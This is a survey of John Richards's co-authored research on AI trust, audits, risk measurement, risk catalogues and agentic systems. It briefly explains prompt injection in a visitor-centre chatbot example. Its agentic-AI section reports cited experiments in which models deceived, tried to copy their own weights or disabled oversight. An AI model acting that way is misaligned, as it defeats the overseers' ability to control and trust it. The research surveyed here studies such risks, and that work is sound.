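Since 2021 Richards has written about why people affected by AI should trust it at all, and about how organisations can find and measure its risks. Most people affected by AI will never read a FactSheet, which is meant for readers such as validators and customers. He wrote all of this work with others, chiefly Bran Knowles of Lancaster University on trust and his IBM colleagues David Piorkowski and Michael Hind on risk, so the positions are shared.

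### Public trust and outside audit

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argued that people seldom choose to use AI. Instead, a bank, an employer or a government office applies it to them, often without their noticing. They objected that much of the research on trust in AI is about a user deciding whether to rely on one particular system. Most people lack the expertise to assess a system or its risks, and even someone who could assess one could not keep up with all of them. People also have no practical way to refuse AI. Public distrust therefore puts little market pressure on companies to improve.

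Hospital patients don't check each doctor's qualifications, because they trust that somebody else has. Knowles and Richards borrowed an account of this kind of trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. In that account, trust depends on signs that people can recognize (a doctor's white coat), on norms with visible penalties for breaking them, and on officials with the power to enforce those norms. In 2021, there were plenty of ethical principles for AI but little agreement on how to apply them, and hardly anyone had both the knowledge and the authority to check compliance. Knowles and Richards thought the public had good reason to be wary. They used trust in AI "as an institution" to mean trust in the whole system of rules and enforcement, not in the companies that make AI.

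Documentation matters in this account because it gives outside auditors something to examine. The auditors would also need agreed measures of qualities such as fairness, and a body of past decisions about particular systems, similar to case law, with which to compare a new one. The public would not have to read the documentation. Knowles and Richards saw little reason to think people could use it as they use food labels, the comparison IBM now makes on its product page. They even suspected that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would reduce trust, by implying that people must check AI for themselves.

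Knowles and Richards argued that documentation kept inside a company is necessary but insufficient. It helps developers choose sound components and gives an ethics review board something to discuss, but the company decides which standards to follow and whether it has met them. This is a notable concession from Richards, who helped invent FactSheets. They also acknowledged that auditors want standard documents while the FactSheet method produces tailored ones, and said only that the two would have to be balanced over time.

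Knowles and Richards argued from theory and did not test whether audits make people trust AI more. They noted that decades of science fiction and marketing had already taught the public to fear it. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), written on behalf of the grassroots organisation Queer in AI, also called for strong outside monitoring, but it added that affected people should take part in design and that power should shift towards those who have little. The paper was not a reply to Knowles and Richards, but it points to a gap in their argument, since an auditor can correctly apply rules that the people affected had no part in writing. Knowles and Richards partly addressed this. They wanted the official meaning of "trustworthy" to answer the public's concerns, and expected lawsuits by members of the public to help shape the norms.

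### The cost of wrongly distrusting people

A second line of work proposes that the public also distrusts AI because people fear it will wrongly label them as untrustworthy. *Humble Machines*, a 2022 preprint by Knowles, Richards, the University at Albany philosopher Jason D'Cruz and IBM's Kush Varshney, sets out the idea. An article called *Humble AI* followed in *Communications of the ACM* in September 2023. In this work, a system is "distrustful" if its owner has set it to avoid the consequences of trusting the wrong person. The term does not imply that the software itself has suspicions.

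A loan shows how this works. The lender can make two mistakes: lending to someone who defaults, or refusing someone who would have repaid. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should lend only when

*probability of repayment > cost of a default ÷ (cost of a default + cost of a wrong refusal)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender counts a default as nine times as costly as a wrong refusal. The threshold is then 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent, so the lender refuses an applicant with an 85 percent chance of repaying. If the lender counts a default as only three times as costly, the threshold falls to 75 percent and she gets the loan.

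The lender is unlikely to discover its mistake, because someone who never receives a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it. A lender that expects most applicants to be unreliable will also take a high refusal rate as a sign that its system works. Landlords, insurers and employers also consult credit scores, so a low score can keep someone from getting a flat or a job, which makes it harder to repair the score. Knowles and colleagues add that, at very strict thresholds, a model may base decisions on weak correlations that have nothing to do with reliability.

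A humbler lender would do several things differently:

- *Look for more evidence.* Some lenders in East Africa use mobile phone data to assess people without bank accounts.
- *Test its own refusals.* It could approve some borderline applicants at random and see who repays.
- *Hand over uncertain cases.* A person would decide those near the threshold, and the applicant might be able to talk to that person.
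- *Count wrong refusals as a serious cost,* even when doing so makes the system less efficient.

These remedies have drawbacks. Looking for more evidence can mean collecting more personal data from people who are already poor. Random approval treats similar applicants differently, and a lower threshold means more defaults. Lenders already have some reason to avoid wrong refusals, because they lose the interest those loans would have earned. Knowles and colleagues leave this interest out to simplify the discussion, though they say a real decision should include it.

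The theory is a plausible but untested explanation of public distrust, and Richards and his co-authors call the work exploratory. Their most vivid example is the British Post Office scandal, in which over 700 people faced prosecution because of faulty accounting software. The scandal shows how badly a false accusation hurts, but it is weak evidence for the part of the theory that concerns AI, because the accusations came from incorrect accounts rather than from a threshold that somebody had set too strictly.

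### Trustworthy by whose standards?

*Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), by Knowles, Jasmine Fledderjohann, Richards and Varshney, is more critical of Richards's own field. "Intersectional" refers to the way disadvantages such as poverty, race and disability combine. The four argued that when experts turn principles of trustworthy AI into indicators for auditors, they risk making privileged people's view of trustworthiness official. Marginalized people may have good reasons to distrust a system that passes every test, and where AI adds to their exclusion, their distrust is healthy. The four proposed rethinking fairness, accountability and transparency to include qualities such as care, openness and humility.

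*Humble Machines* gives the example of Indiana, which automated its welfare decisions to cut costs. Thousands of people lost benefits they were entitled to. An auditor might have caught the errors, but a claimant could also object to the system's aim, which was to find people to remove.

This partly conflicts with the 2021 paper, in which Knowles and Richards presented audits against agreed standards as the route to public trust. The later argument implies that such audits could certify harmful systems. But they had deliberately left "trustworthy" undefined so that the community could work out its meaning. The two positions are compatible if marginalized people help write the standards and auditors can reject a system for its purpose as well as its performance.

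### Can a number describe AI risk?

Auditors also need to know what to measure. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, considered an organisation that has bought or inherited a model and has no record of how anyone built it. It may be too late to write a good FactSheet. An assessor can still send the model inputs and study its outputs, much as a home inspector examines a finished house. The three proposed measuring five kinds of risk:

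- *Performance:* how often the model is wrong, and how it copes with cases unlike its training data.
- *Fairness:* whether it treats one group worse than another for no relevant reason.
- *Privacy:* whether an attacker could use it to infer personal facts about people in the training data.
- *Robustness:* whether someone could manipulate the result by making small changes to the input.
- *Explainability:* whether a person can find out why it made a particular decision.

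The case for scores is that they are consistent and comparable. A buyer could compare two models, and a regulator could tell companies exactly which results to achieve. Regulation at the time mostly prescribed procedures. New York City, for example, required bias audits of hiring software but set no passing score.

Piorkowski and colleagues raised several objections to scores themselves. Researchers have devised more than 70 measures of fairness, based on different ideas of fairness, and people without expertise struggle to choose among them or interpret the results. Every measure also discards information, as a credit score does about a borrower. Combining several measures into one score discards more and may hide a serious weakness. The risks that matter also depend on how a model is used. Fairness to people is irrelevant to a model that looks for manufacturing defects, so a standard score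 would include irrelevant measures, but tailored scores would be hard to compare. Piorkowski and colleagues left this last problem open.

To address the rest, they sensibly proposed using numbers alongside descriptions, as a doctor takes blood samples but also asks how the patient feels. Their conclusion that suitable measures already existed was too optimistic, since they also reported that the field still needed ways to assess how explainable a model is.

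### From a list of risks to a particular use

Generative AI soon added new risks. Models that write text can produce fluent falsehoods, and users can trick them with carefully worded prompts. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue of such risks, which has the same name. Richards is one of 20 authors, listed alphabetically, so his share of the work is unclear. The catalogue groups risks by whether they arise in the data that go into a model, while the model runs, in its output, or outside the technology, as with effects on jobs.

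Each entry in the Atlas defines a risk, explains why it matters and, where possible, gives a real example. Accompanying open-source tools match the entries to other catalogues, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, and use a language model to suggest which risks apply to a given project. Bagehorn and colleagues report that many of IBM's business customers have used the Atlas to think through their risks, but they offer no evidence that it has prevented any harm.

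Three months later, some of the same people pointed out a limitation of all such catalogues, which is that they give little guidance on which risks matter for a particular project. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, by Piorkowski, Richards, Hind and Jacquelyn Martino, addresses that gap. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, and the same flaw can be trivial in one job and serious in another. A faulty summary of a film review does little harm, whereas a faulty summary of a contract might do a lot. The four set these requirements for a method of identifying risks:

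1. It should consider every part of the system, including its use, the setting, the data, the model and the prompts.
2. The use should determine which risks matter.
3. It should link each risk to the part it comes from, and to the stage of development at which someone knows enough to judge it.
4. People who know little about AI risk should be able to understand it.

Their example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project's owner fills in the first questionnaire before anyone has chosen a model. Visitors will type their own questions and see the answers, and some visitors may be malicious. These facts indicate a risk of prompt injection, in which a user words a prompt to make the model misbehave.

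Next, a data scientist checks the chosen model's documentation to see whether its makers screened the training data for toxic content. If the documentation doesn't mention screening, Piorkowski and his co-authors would flag toxic output too, though they leave that choice to the organisation. A third questionnaire covers whether the model's licence permits this use. Reviewers then use the owner's description of the chatbot's purpose and users to decide which flagged risks are real concerns.

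The third requirement addresses the forgetting that Richards had seen in the FactSheet studies. But the framework is preliminary. It covers only five risks, and no project team had tried it. Its rules came from a panel of five researchers, one of whom was also an author. Model makers often disclose little, so a rule that treats missing information as a warning could flag nearly everything. The framework also omits risks to society, such as effects on jobs and the environment. Piorkowski and his co-authors say these need a different approach.

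### Agents, apologies and the latest work

All these methods assess one model or one use at a time. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach misses risks that arise when AI agents work together. Richards is one of the 14 authors, all from IBM Research. They define agency as the ability to act towards a goal, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when those outcomes change. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it cannot adapt. A group of agents may meet it more fully than any of its members.

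When a person delegates a task to one agent, that agent may set a smaller goal for a second, which may set another for a third. The longer the chain, the less the original instruction limits what happens at the end. People are too slow to check every step, and a supervising agent would itself need supervision. Miehling and colleagues suggest borrowing from the law and economics of contracts, which deal with who decides when an agreement doesn't cover a situation. Agents could make fast, routine choices and leave irreversible ones to people. Even then, many small, safe decisions can add up to a dangerous one.

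The weakest part of the paper is its account of how groups of agents could come to reason about causes or monitor their own thinking. It relies on analogies with infants and brains, and the authors report no experiments. They concede that such abilities would not appear automatically. Another worry is that a theory of how agents become more capable could help people build more powerful ones. They reply that they do not necessarily favour building such agents, and that people need to understand these abilities to limit the risks.

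This paper is the closest Richards has come to discussing loss of control over AI. It cites experiments in which models behaved deceptively, tried to copy their own weights or disabled oversight, and warns that such behaviour will become harder to detect and control. It does not discuss human extinction or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Richards has no known public position on extreme AI risk.

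Richards also co-wrote *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) with eight others from IBM and the University at Albany. In the study, 162 people chose between apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake. The chatbot had got a booking time wrong, invented a research citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving. The choices were a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of the error, and an acknowledgement of the harm.

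People generally preferred the explanation, but for the biased career advice they favoured the apology that acknowledged harm, and for the invented citation they had no clear preference. They were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong booking time than after either of the other mistakes.

This need not contradict the 2021 claim that explanations do not build public trust, because that claim was about people subject to systems they never chose, whereas this study was about users talking to a chatbot. The participants were also reading about a fictional user, Alice, whose problem the chatbot always fixed, so the study measured which apology people liked and not whether any apology repaired trust. A pleasing apology does not make a chatbot more reliable, and one that restored trust without any improvement would be a cause for concern.

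In 2024 Richards also co-wrote a paper on conversational maxims for exchanges between people and AI, and took part in a conference tutorial with Knowles and Piorkowski. IBM Research lists his NeurIPS 2025 paper, written with Martino and others, without a title. The newest entries on that list and in the bibliography *John T. Richards* are from 2025.
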